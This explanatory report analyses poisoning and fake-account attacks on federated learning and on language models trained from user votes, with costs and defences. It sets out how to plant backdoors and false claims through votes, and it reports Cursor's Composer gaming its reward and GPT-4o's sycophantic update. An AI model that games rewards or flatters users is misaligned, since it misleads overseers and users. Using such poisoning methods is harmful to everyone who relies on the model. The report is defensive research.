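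Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some planted behaviors faded faster than others in both of their tasks. The false label for green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of striped walls, probably because honest devices had more pictures resembling green cars. In word prediction, a planted sentence faded faster if it had a common opening phrase or an uncommon final word. One of these faster-fading examples still lasted more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

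The word model's structure helps the attacker. About 94% of its parameters describe individual words, and a device changes only those for words in its own text. If nobody else types the attacker's sentence, almost no other device's updates will correct what the model learns from it. An attacker with a tiny share of the training weight across the whole model may therefore have nearly all of it for that sentence.

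*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that confines the poisoned update to parameters that change little during training, so later honest updates interfere with it less. Across ten language and image tasks, this roughly doubled how long the best existing backdoors could last.

Later results are more mixed. In the 2026 retest by Chen and colleagues, Neurotoxin had little success on the hospital records at any share of attackers they tried. They measured success near the end of training rather than after the attackers had left, so this doesn't contradict the finding about durability, but it suggests that the attack may fail to plant anything durable in the first place. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish as training continues.

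An attacker who takes part in later training rounds can plant the behaviour again before it fades. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of participants could keep a backdoor in place this way without reducing the model's normal accuracy.

A training round for a phone keyboard takes two or three minutes, so 20 rounds take 40 to 60 minutes. A backdoor that fades within 20 rounds would disappear long before the end of a five-day training run, unless the attacker planted it in the last hour. But if it is still there when the operator releases the model, it stops fading, because the copy on users' phones doesn't change until the next release.

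## Measuring the risk from accounts that rate a language model

An account that rates a chatbot has far less control over the model than a fake phone has in federated learning. But several widely used models learn from users' reactions, and in one set of experiments a couple of hundred reactions were enough to make a small model favour a false claim.

### How reactions reach the parameters

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains unusually often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions programmers accept, then uses reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's actions a numerical reward and makes high-reward actions more likely. In September 2025, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took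 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model every few months.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

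Jain gives a simplified reward that we can use to calculate what an attacker would need. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Now suppose honest programmers accept a certain unsafe suggestion 5% of the time, while an attacker's accounts always accept it. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the reactions to that suggestion, the overall acceptance rate is $\nu + 0.05(1-\nu)$. This exceeds 25% once $\nu$ passes about 21%, so the attacker doesn't need a majority. For a common suggestion, 21% of the reactions would take a huge number of accounts, but for one that only comes up with an obscure code library, a handful might do. Cursor's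 real reward is more complicated, so the exact threshold would differ.

Composer has already exploited mistakes in its reward without any attacker. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

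Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because they want to get work done and react badly when the model fails them. This assumes that users are sincere, and the article doesn't discuss insincere ones. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would give a dishonest account a larger share of each version's training.

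Meta has been more cautious with users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained separate models to predict reactions such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a decision to keep chatting. It experimented with using these predictions to train the chat model, then concluded that they were unsuitable as direct rewards for several reasons:

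- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.
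- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta's reward model preferred the answers of V12, a failed release, in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed V12 into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable.

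Meta's main reward now comes from trained annotators who compare answers. Predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the chat only help to rank candidate answers for the training set. Meta's reasons for this arrangement don't concern attackers, but it probably weakens attacks too, because a false vote has to change a predictor first and then compete with the annotators' choices.

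Meta also removes near-duplicate prompts and limits each character to 3% of the training conversations so that popular characters don't dominate the data. The limit doesn't prevent one attacker from supplying nearly all of the few conversations with an unpopular character.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to shape the model's behaviour, and reports 500 million weekly users.

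OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' votes as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably made the shift toward flattery worse.

By OpenAI's explanation, no attacker was involved. Large numbers of honest users tended to vote the same way, and the company gave their votes more influence than before. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it is good evidence that ratings can help shift a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

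The shift also got past OpenAI's checks. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway.

The attacker's share in such a system depends partly on how much weight the company gives to ratings. Suppose ratings supply 10% of the total reward and an attacker casts half the votes on one subject. The attacker then supplies 5% of the reward weight on that subject, if the other rewards also depend on whether the answer is right. But if those rewards only cover politeness and clear writing, they will be the same for a false statement about an obscure company as for a true one. Only the ratings will then differ between the two statements, so the attacker's effective share will be 50%.

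Providers can also learn from what users write after an answer, such as "great job" or "that's wrong". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi studied such reactions in two public collections of chat logs. Complaints were common in later turns, but praise was rare. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these prompts, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused.

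Honest praise can therefore teach a model bad habits even without an attacker. Praise is also rare, so an attacker could supply much of the praise on a subject with a few false compliments. Sorting feedback automatically adds errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label each message in full conversations as praise, criticism or neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

### Teaching a model a false claim

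*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker can do with prompts and votes alone. The attacker's main obstacle is that the model has to produce the false answer before anyone can approve it.

Hillel and colleagues got around this by wording the prompt so that the model gives either a false answer or a harmless one, with roughly equal probability. The attacker then approves the false one. An even split works best because the attacker needs false answers to approve, but a model that always gives them has little left to learn. The prompt should also resemble the questions ordinary users will ask later, so that the model applies what it has learned to them.

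They tested this first step on three models. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Of the two open models, each with seven billion parameters, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B included it in 68% of its answers.

Most of the training experiments used Zephyr-7B. Of the 2,000 ratings in the training set, 200 came from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The training method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. It makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it penalizes large departures from the original model. The researchers then tested the model with ordinary questions without the attacker's special wording.

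| What the attacker wanted | Result in multiple-choice tests | Result with open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model says that an invented animal exists | Rose from 5% to 65% | Little or no effect |
| The model believes false financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| The model writes insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% of answers |

The insecure code did not check that a website was genuine, so someone could intercept the data a program sent to it.

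A simpler version of the attack, which left out the question that ordinary users would ask, raised belief in the invented animal to 51%, compared with 65% for the full attack. Putting false questions and answers directly into the training set raised it to 97%. The attack was therefore weaker when it had to work through votes, but still harmful.

The poisoned models did about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning.

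Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of clean ratings in the false financial news experiment. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the total.

### Where the attack was weak

In the multiple-choice tests, the model only picked between a true statement and a false one. A model that picks the false statement when given both may never produce it in answer to an open question, which is the kind most people ask chatbots.

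For the invented animal and the false news, the attack worked poorly in open-ended tests. With training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. The researchers had to raise the total to 10,000 ratings and poison half of them to get false answers, and even then only in 16% of cases.

Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible reason why insecure code was different. The model had already learned both the safe and the unsafe way to write the request, so the votes only had to make it favour one of them. With the invented animal, the votes had to override what the model already knew and teach it something new. If this explanation is right, coding assistants and other models that choose between familiar options, such as two well-known products, are more exposed than chatbots that answer factual questions. The evidence so far covers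 only one kind of insecure code.

The attack also had a much smaller effect under another training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% with open-ended questions. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below 65%. Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable" to those under KTO, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

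They also describe the financial news results as conservative, because the model already chose the false news 34% of the time and the attack had to overcome that noise. It seems at least as likely that this uncertainty helped the attack. A model that is already unsure should be easier to sway, and the attack itself relies on finding prompts where the model could give either answer.

The honest ratings were also a stand-in, taken from a general dataset, so few of them can have been about the false headlines. One of those headlines reported a sudden fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Users of a real service ask about the S&P 500 every day, and some would reject a false answer. The 73% result therefore applies when hardly any honest users contradict the attacker.

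### Number and share of poisoned examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in offline training. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

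The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same result held for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller set of examples. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

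This is consistent with the idea that an attacker's influence depends on their share of the data. The clean data didn't contain the trigger phrase, so the attacker supplied 100% of the data about how to respond to it. Adding clean text lowered the attacker's share of the whole dataset but not their share of the data containing the trigger. The earlier limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ gives no finite bound when $\nu$ is 100%.

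A simplified model shows how number and share work together. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a language model makes a certain false claim, starting at zero. Each training example about the claim moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1 if the example is false, or towards 0 if it is honest. Examples about anything else leave $\theta$ alone. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the examples about the claim, evenly mixed with the honest ones, then after $m$ such examples the expected value is

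$$\theta_m = \nu\left(1 - (1-\eta)^m\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, this gives:

| False examples | Honest examples about the claim | Unrelated examples | Expected $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 250 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 2,250 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

The number of examples about a claim determines how close $\theta$ gets to its limit, and the attacker's share of those examples sets the limit. Unrelated data affects neither. An attacker therefore needs enough false examples for the model to learn from, and few enough honest examples about the same claim. In both sets of experiments, the clean data contained almost no such honest examples.

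A hundred false votes would make up 77% of the total for the small company with 30 honest votes a month, but only 0.2% for a popular subject with 50,000 honest votes. If Hillel and colleagues had added honest ratings about the false headlines instead of general ones, the attack would probably have weakened much sooner.

Real language models don't store each claim separately, so training on unrelated data can disturb what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues tested this with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger gradually worked less often. How quickly it declined depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

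The amount of data in each training step also matters. Hillel and colleagues used 33 ratings per step in their multiple-choice experiments, so adding 10,000 clean ratings added about 300 steps but did not shrink the steps that contained poison. If a provider averages hundreds of thousands of reactions into one step, 100 false ones should have less effect, unless the provider also makes the step larger. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer needs large batches because its reward signal is noisy. These large batches may also give Cursor some unintended protection, but nobody has published a test of this.

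The results for documents don't apply directly to ratings, because Souly's attacker writes the whole document, while a rater depends on what the model produces. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a polite and cautious assistant.

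### Untested conditions

Neither study attacked a provider's real training process. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the votes, whereas Meta puts a predictor and paid annotators between the votes and the training, and OpenAI combines votes with other rewards. Commercial providers may also filter votes in ways they don't publish. These steps probably make an attack harder, but no one has measured how much.

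In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, a program assembled and labelled the ratings, and no accounts were involved. The paper's claim that "a single unprivileged user" can change the model for everyone assumes that one person can cast a hundred or more similar votes and that the provider trains on all of them. If a provider counted at most ten votes per account on any subject, 200 votes on one subject would require 20 accounts.

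Each experiment was also a single training run on a fixed dataset, so no one has tested the attack in online learning. Repeated updates could help the attacker, because once an update makes the model more likely to state a false claim, the attacker has more false answers to approve. Spreading votes over several updates might also help. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into each training step, and suggested that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

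Repeated updates could also work against the attacker. Once the false claim appears in ordinary answers, honest users can vote it down, which lowers the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject. This depends on whether other users ask about the subject and recognise the error, and few programmers would notice, for example, a missing security check in code that runs correctly.

The risk also depends on which model each update starts from. A planted claim can persist after the false votes have left the window if the provider keeps adjusting the current model, but it disappears with those votes if the provider goes back to a clean model and retrains it on recent votes only.

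The largest commercial models are also untested. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a prompt could draw out the false answer, and they couldn't retrain it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most, but that model dates from 2023 and the attacker wrote the examples in full. They also cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to poisoned data. It is unknown whether that holds for votes. A larger model may learn a false claim from fewer approvals, or its existing knowledge of the subject may make it less susceptible.

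## Making fake devices and accounts costly

A server can't see who is behind an account or a device, so one person can send it messages under many names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that, in practice, a network can't tell real participants from copies without help from somebody who knows them.

If a network sends every newcomer a puzzle that takes a cheap phone ten seconds to solve, an attacker whose hardware is 500 times as fast can solve 500 puzzles in that time and register 500 identities. The network also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers only as they join, a single machine can solve one puzzle after another and register any number of identities. Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep checking that each identity still holds the data it received, but honest participants then have to fill most of their storage with test data.

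Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If five members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls five can admit as many more as they like.

That leaves a trusted authority that gives each party one identity. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that the authority does this. The operator of a keyboard or a chatbot runs the server and can refuse anyone, but it doesn't know who its users are. It has to rely on records kept by others, such as a phone company, a bank, a phone manufacturer or a licensing board. Douceur warns that this is fragile, because the other party may change its system for unrelated reasons. One of his examples is a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, just as a new privacy feature was about to let computers change theirs.

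Each check also has a price for honest people:

| Check | Honest contributors it shuts out | What the operator learns about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone number | People without a number of their own | A number that a phone company can often link to a name |
| Payment or paid licence | People without a bank card or the money | Usually a name and billing details |
| Identity document | People without papers, or unwilling to show them | Legal name |
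| Hardware attestation | Owners of old or modified devices | That the device is genuine, and sometimes which device it is |
| Minimum account age | Newcomers, for a while | Little, but each account needs a lasting record |
| Detection of linked accounts | People who share an address, a device or unusual tastes | Who is connected to whom |

### Phone numbers

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone. Sellers get round this check by receiving the codes on racks of SIM cards and passing them on to buyers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, describes an index that tracks the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

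The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification code sent to a Japanese number cost $4.93 and one sent to an Australian number cost $3.24. The researchers attribute these high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. A code cost $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. An operator that accepts numbers from every country therefore gets little protection from Japan's high prices, since an attacker can buy British numbers instead.

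The cheapest codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business use, but they can hardly tell a SIM card in a rack from one in somebody's phone. Blocking virtual numbers raises the attacker's costs but also turns away honest people who use them.

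One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so the seller can recover its cost many times over. The check needs the card only until the text arrives, which is the same weakness as in Douceur's puzzles. If the operator sends another code every month, the attacker has to keep the number.

Laws can reduce the supply of phone numbers for fake accounts. The UK banned SIM farms in April 2025. That September, sellers suspended sales of Russian numbers after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, but sellers in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

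### Payments and licences

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend strong authentication for systems like the launch detector, and expect attacks to take more money or effort if credentials require a payment, a licence or a secret signing key. They add that some systems can't use strong authentication because their contributors need to stay anonymous.

A licence fee of $5 a month would make 10,000 fake devices cost $50,000 a month. It would do much less against the attacks on the launch detector, which needed only one computer. The attacker could buy one licence or take over a computer that already had one. Free trials, stolen cards and licences that cover a whole household would also lower the cost per identity.

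Checking identity documents is stricter, but sellers get around it too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that openly sells TikTok accounts labelled as having passed China's real-name check. Another shop sells "high trust" Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a device proves that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a protected chip. When the device tries to contribute, the server sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with a description of the software the device booted, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An emulated phone fails this check because it has no such key.

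If this works, an attacker can no longer run hundreds of fake phones on one computer and needs a real phone for each. At an assumed $30 per used phone, 10,000 would cost $300,000, plus electricity and space. But the attacker could reuse the phones for other attacks or resell them, and sellers of phone verification already operate large banks of phones.

The operator also has to count devices rather than accounts, because one genuine phone can pass the test for one account, sign out and pass it for the next. But counting devices means recognising each one when it returns, which reduces anonymity. Manufacturers can protect privacy by putting the same key in a large batch of phones. But if somebody extracts that key from one chip, an emulator can use it, and blocking the key would shut out every honest owner in the batch.

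Douceur discussed an early system that stored keys in hardware and classed it as another form of trusted authority. The operator trusts the manufacturer to protect its keys and report a device's software accurately.

### Waiting periods and the cost of a 1% share

An operator can also ignore contributions from new accounts. X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts, requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate that keeping a suitable phone number costs about $3 a month, based on cheap prepaid plans.

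That figure allows a rough calculation of what a waiting period adds. If every account has equal weight and there are $H$ honest accounts, an attacker who wants a share $\nu$ needs

$$A = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,H$$

fake accounts. With 990,000 honest accounts, a 1% share takes 10,000 fakes. The last column of the table gives the cost of 30 fakes, which would cast half the votes about the small company from earlier, with its 30 honest votes a month.

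| What the operator requires | Cost per account | 1% of the whole model | Half the votes about the small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code to a UK number, no wait | $0.10 | $1,000 | $3 |
| One code to a US number, no wait | $0.26 | $2,600 | $7.80 |
| One code to a US number, then a 30-day wait | $0.26 | $2,600 | $7.80 |
| A 30-day wait, with a second code to the same number at the end | $3 | $30,000 | $90 |
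| The same, if the operator catches half the fakes during the wait | $6 | $60,000 | $180 |

The wait raises the cost only if the account costs money to keep or the operator uses the time to look for fakes. The second code raises the cost more than elevenfold. That might deter somebody who wants 1% of the whole model, but $90 is still cheap for a company that wants to damage a competitor.

These are the costs of making accounts, not market prices for accounts that are already 30 days old. According to the University of Cambridge, some small sellers create accounts and look after them until somebody buys them. An attacker who buys from one of these sellers doesn't have to wait, though the seller will presumably charge for the time.

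Waiting periods also exclude honest newcomers, which slightly helps the attacker. If 10% of the 990,000 honest accounts are under 30 days old, only 891,000 count, and 9,000 fakes are enough for a 1% share. In a new app where most people joined this month, the effect would be much larger. The model also gets no training data from new users during their first month, when they may behave differently from other users.

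### Linked accounts

Instead of charging for each account, an operator can look for groups of accounts that one person controls. One method uses friendships between accounts. An attacker can connect thousands of fake accounts to each other but has to persuade real people to connect with them, so the fakes form a cluster with few links to everybody else.

One such system, SybilLimit, allows about $g \cdot w$ fake accounts, where $g$ is the number of links between fake accounts and honest users, and $w$ is roughly the number of steps after which a random walk from friend to friend could have reached anyone in the honest network. With ten links and $w = 10$, an attacker can have about 100 fake accounts.

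Liu, Gao and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (2015), found that this kind of limit can fail over time. It applies to the number of fakes at any one moment, so an attacker can delete some and register others without exceeding it. They give the example of an attacker who returns to a vote under new names. They also cite evidence that the starting assumption is too optimistic, because many people on social networks accept requests from strangers.

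Replacing accounts is a particular problem for online learning, because a contribution can outlast the account that sent it. If an attacker keeps 100 accounts at a time, uses each for one vote and replaces them all every week, a model trained on the last 30 days of votes learns from more than 400 of the attacker's votes. The operator should count identities over the whole window and delete the contributions of accounts it bans. A 30-day waiting period for new accounts also helps. If the operator bans ten fakes a day, an attacker who wants to keep 100 active needs about 300 more in the waiting period.

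Many systems, including phone keyboards, have no data on friendships between users, but their operators can look for shared internet addresses, shared devices or accounts that keep rating the same things. These checks can wrongly flag a family, an office or a fan club. They also miss accounts that an attacker has made to look unrelated.

Selvam and colleagues simulated an attack by fake accounts on Community Notes. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, so fake accounts that all appear to share the same opinions achieve little. The simulated attacker first gave 100 accounts different apparent opinions by having each rate 100 older notes. If a few accounts like these then rated a chosen note helpful, their ratings could look like a broad consensus. Among notes with below-median scores, 7.0% needed fewer than ten false ratings to pass the publication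 threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is based on accounts with more extreme apparent opinions than the simulated accounts reached.

The paper estimates the cost of the attack as

$$C = n_v\,n_a\,c_a + n_v\,c_v$$

- $n_v$ is the number of false ratings that the attack needs.
- $n_a$ is the number of accounts the attacker needs for each rating.
- $c_a$ is the cost of an account, about $3 a month.
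- $c_v$ is the cost of casting a rating, about $0.05.

Ten ratings from ten accounts kept for one month cost $30.50. Keeping the accounts for six months would raise that to $180.50. Choosing raters at random would raise it more. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, the attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating that counted, and ten ratings would cost about $3,000.

X now uses a milder version. Anyone can still rate any note, but the system also calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and the paper doesn't report how well this version has worked against real attackers. The simulation left out the system's other protections, which include a search for accounts that often rate together.

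Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, shows each voter answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who could usually recognise the models from their answers. Moving one model from second place to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them because that model usually didn't appear. The site was adding a login requirement, which would let it limit prompts per account, though people may vote differently once they have to sign in.

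Random selection works less well for chatbot ratings because the attacker can choose the subject. To counter this, the operator would have to ask other users about the same subject.

### An identity gate for hospitals

Hospitals are easier to identify than phone owners because public authorities already license them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested a system that accepts model updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. The issuer checks the hospital's papers and signs a credential for its digital key. In each training round, the hospital uses that key to register a fingerprint of its update on a blockchain, and the server ignores any update without a registered fingerprint.

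They divided 546,028 real hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients died in hospital. From the tenth round of training, they added up to 15 Sybils, at most 60% of participants. They measured the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, most versions of the model scored between 0.87 and 0.90.

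When 15 Sybils all sent the same random numbers, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to devices whose updates resemble each other, gave the Sybils no weight and scored 0.888. Every other defence that used only the updates failed.

The researchers then had each Sybil add its own random noise. This made the Sybils less similar to each other than the honest hospitals were, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. With only five Sybils, the attacker's share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to 100% by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

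| Attack | FoolsGold | Gate, then average | Gate, then median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 identical Sybils | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 5 Sybils with added noise | 0.464 | 0.873 | Not tested |
| 10 Sybils trained on reversed outcomes | 0.892 | 0.873 | Not tested |
| Largest genuine hospital reverses its outcomes | Not tested | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| Two largest genuine hospitals reverse theirs | Not tested | 0.411 | 0.893 |

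The gate rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register. This confirms that the software works but is a weak test of the idea, because the experiment assumed an honest issuer who never gave a Sybil a credential. A careless or corrupt issuer would let Sybils in. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the public record would at least show whom the issuer had approved.

They also acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates would exclude the same Sybils at almost no cost. The blockchain lets every hospital check who took part without trusting the server's operator. Registering one round for ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

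The last two rows of the table show attacks by genuine hospitals with valid credentials, which trained on records with the death and survival labels swapped. When the largest hospital did this, the model's score under the gate with plain averaging held up in two of three runs but fell to 0.480 in the third. When the two largest did it, the score fell to about 0.2 in two of three runs, so the model mostly ranked survivors as more at risk than patients who died.

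The average weighted each hospital by its amount of data. In one of the random divisions, the largest of the ten hospitals had 105,576 admissions, about 19% of the records. Replacing the average with a median stopped both attacks, because the median gives every hospital equal weight and the attackers controlled only two of the ten. But these attackers reversed every outcome, and nobody tested a hospital that targeted a rare condition few of the others treat.

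### Genuine devices under an attacker's control

Identity checks limit how many contributors an attacker can control, but not what each one can submit. One phone that passes every identity check can still send an update large enough to replace an unprotected model, and one licensed computer can still falsely report a thousand program launches.

These measures also don't keep out a genuine device that an attacker has taken over. It already has a phone number, a paid licence, a valid hardware key and perhaps years of honest contributions, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for credentials or wait to build up a record.

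*XFED* argues that malware is a more realistic way to gain many contributors than fake devices, which risk failing the server's checks. In its hypothetical attack on a system like Gboard, malware spreads through harmful apps or a compromised software update and looks for signs that the phone takes part in federated learning. It then changes each model update just before the phone sends it. The infected phones never communicate with each other, so the system's operator can't find them by looking for traffic between them.

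Attestation might catch this malware if it altered the software that the phone reports on. It would probably miss malware that broke into a running program after the phone had started normally. *XFED* didn't test either case, and its attacks ran in simulation.

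## Capping and combining contributions

A server can limit each contributor's influence with five controls, applied in this order:

1. Reject invalid values.
2. Limit how often each identity can contribute.
3. Even out the volume of data behind each contribution.
4. Clip contributions that are too large.
5. Combine what is left, using a rule that a few extreme values can't dominate.

The order matters because a later step can undo an earlier one. If the server clipped each update and then multiplied it by the number of training examples the phone claimed to have, a fake phone could claim a million examples and regain the influence that clipping had removed.

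### Checks and limits before combining

An invalid value is one that no honest contributor could have sent, such as a negative launch count, an update with the wrong number of parameters or a vote on an answer that the account never received. The value "not a number", which computers use for results like zero divided by zero, needs its own check. If one contributor sends it, the average becomes "not a number". It can also get past a size check that only tests whether a value is larger than the limit, because the result of that test is false.

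Limits per identity work best when they cover the whole training window and apply separately to each part of the model. In the invented spam filter, a limit of 50 presses a day per account didn't stop the knee cream spammer, whose 20 accounts made 300 presses, as many as honest users did. Suppose the honest presses came from 250 people, and the provider counts only one press per account for each product in 30 days. The spammer's share then falls from 50% to 7%, with 20 presses against 250. To get back to 50%, they would need 250 accounts. The same kind of limit suits chatbot ratings, where clipping has little effect because every thumbs up is the same size.

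Capping the number of records counted per account limits the influence of contributors who send far more data than others. In the earlier example of 100 accounts, one account supplied 3,300 of the 13,200 records. If the server counts at most 300 records per account, that account's share falls from 25% to 3%, and with a limit of 100 it falls to 1%. The cap will also discard some legitimate records.

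The launch detector tests showed that equal weights aren't enough, because one computer could put half its weight on a single pair of programs. Limiting each computer's contribution to any pair would prevent this. In the earlier example, 1,000 false launches raised a suspicious pair's score from 0.001 to about 0.99. If the server counted at most ten launches of any pair per computer, one attacking computer could raise the score only to 0.011. But the limit would also reduce the counts of common pairs, so the operator would have to retune the detector. The F-Secure tests didn't include such a limit.

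### Clipping and its worst case

Clipping leaves small updates alone and shortens large ones without changing their direction:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update, $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and $C$ is the limit on that length. Without this limit, a single update can replace the whole model, as described earlier.

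With clipping, the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose $k$ of the $m$ contributors in each round are attackers, everyone has equal weight, and the server multiplies the average by a step size $\eta$ before adding it to the model. Each attacker adds at most $C$ to the sum, so together they move the model by at most $\eta kC/m$ in one round. If they push in the same direction for $T$ rounds, their direct contribution to the shift is at most

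$$\frac{\eta\, T\, k\, C}{m}$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $C = 1$, ten attackers among 1,000 contributors can directly move the model by 0.01 per round, or 30 over 3,000 rounds, if all ten take part in every round. If the server instead picks 1,000 phones at random from a million each round, ten fake phones get about 30 turns in total over the same period, so they can directly move the model by at most 0.03 on average. Letting each phone join at most three times guarantees that the ten phones' total contribution never exceeds 0.03.

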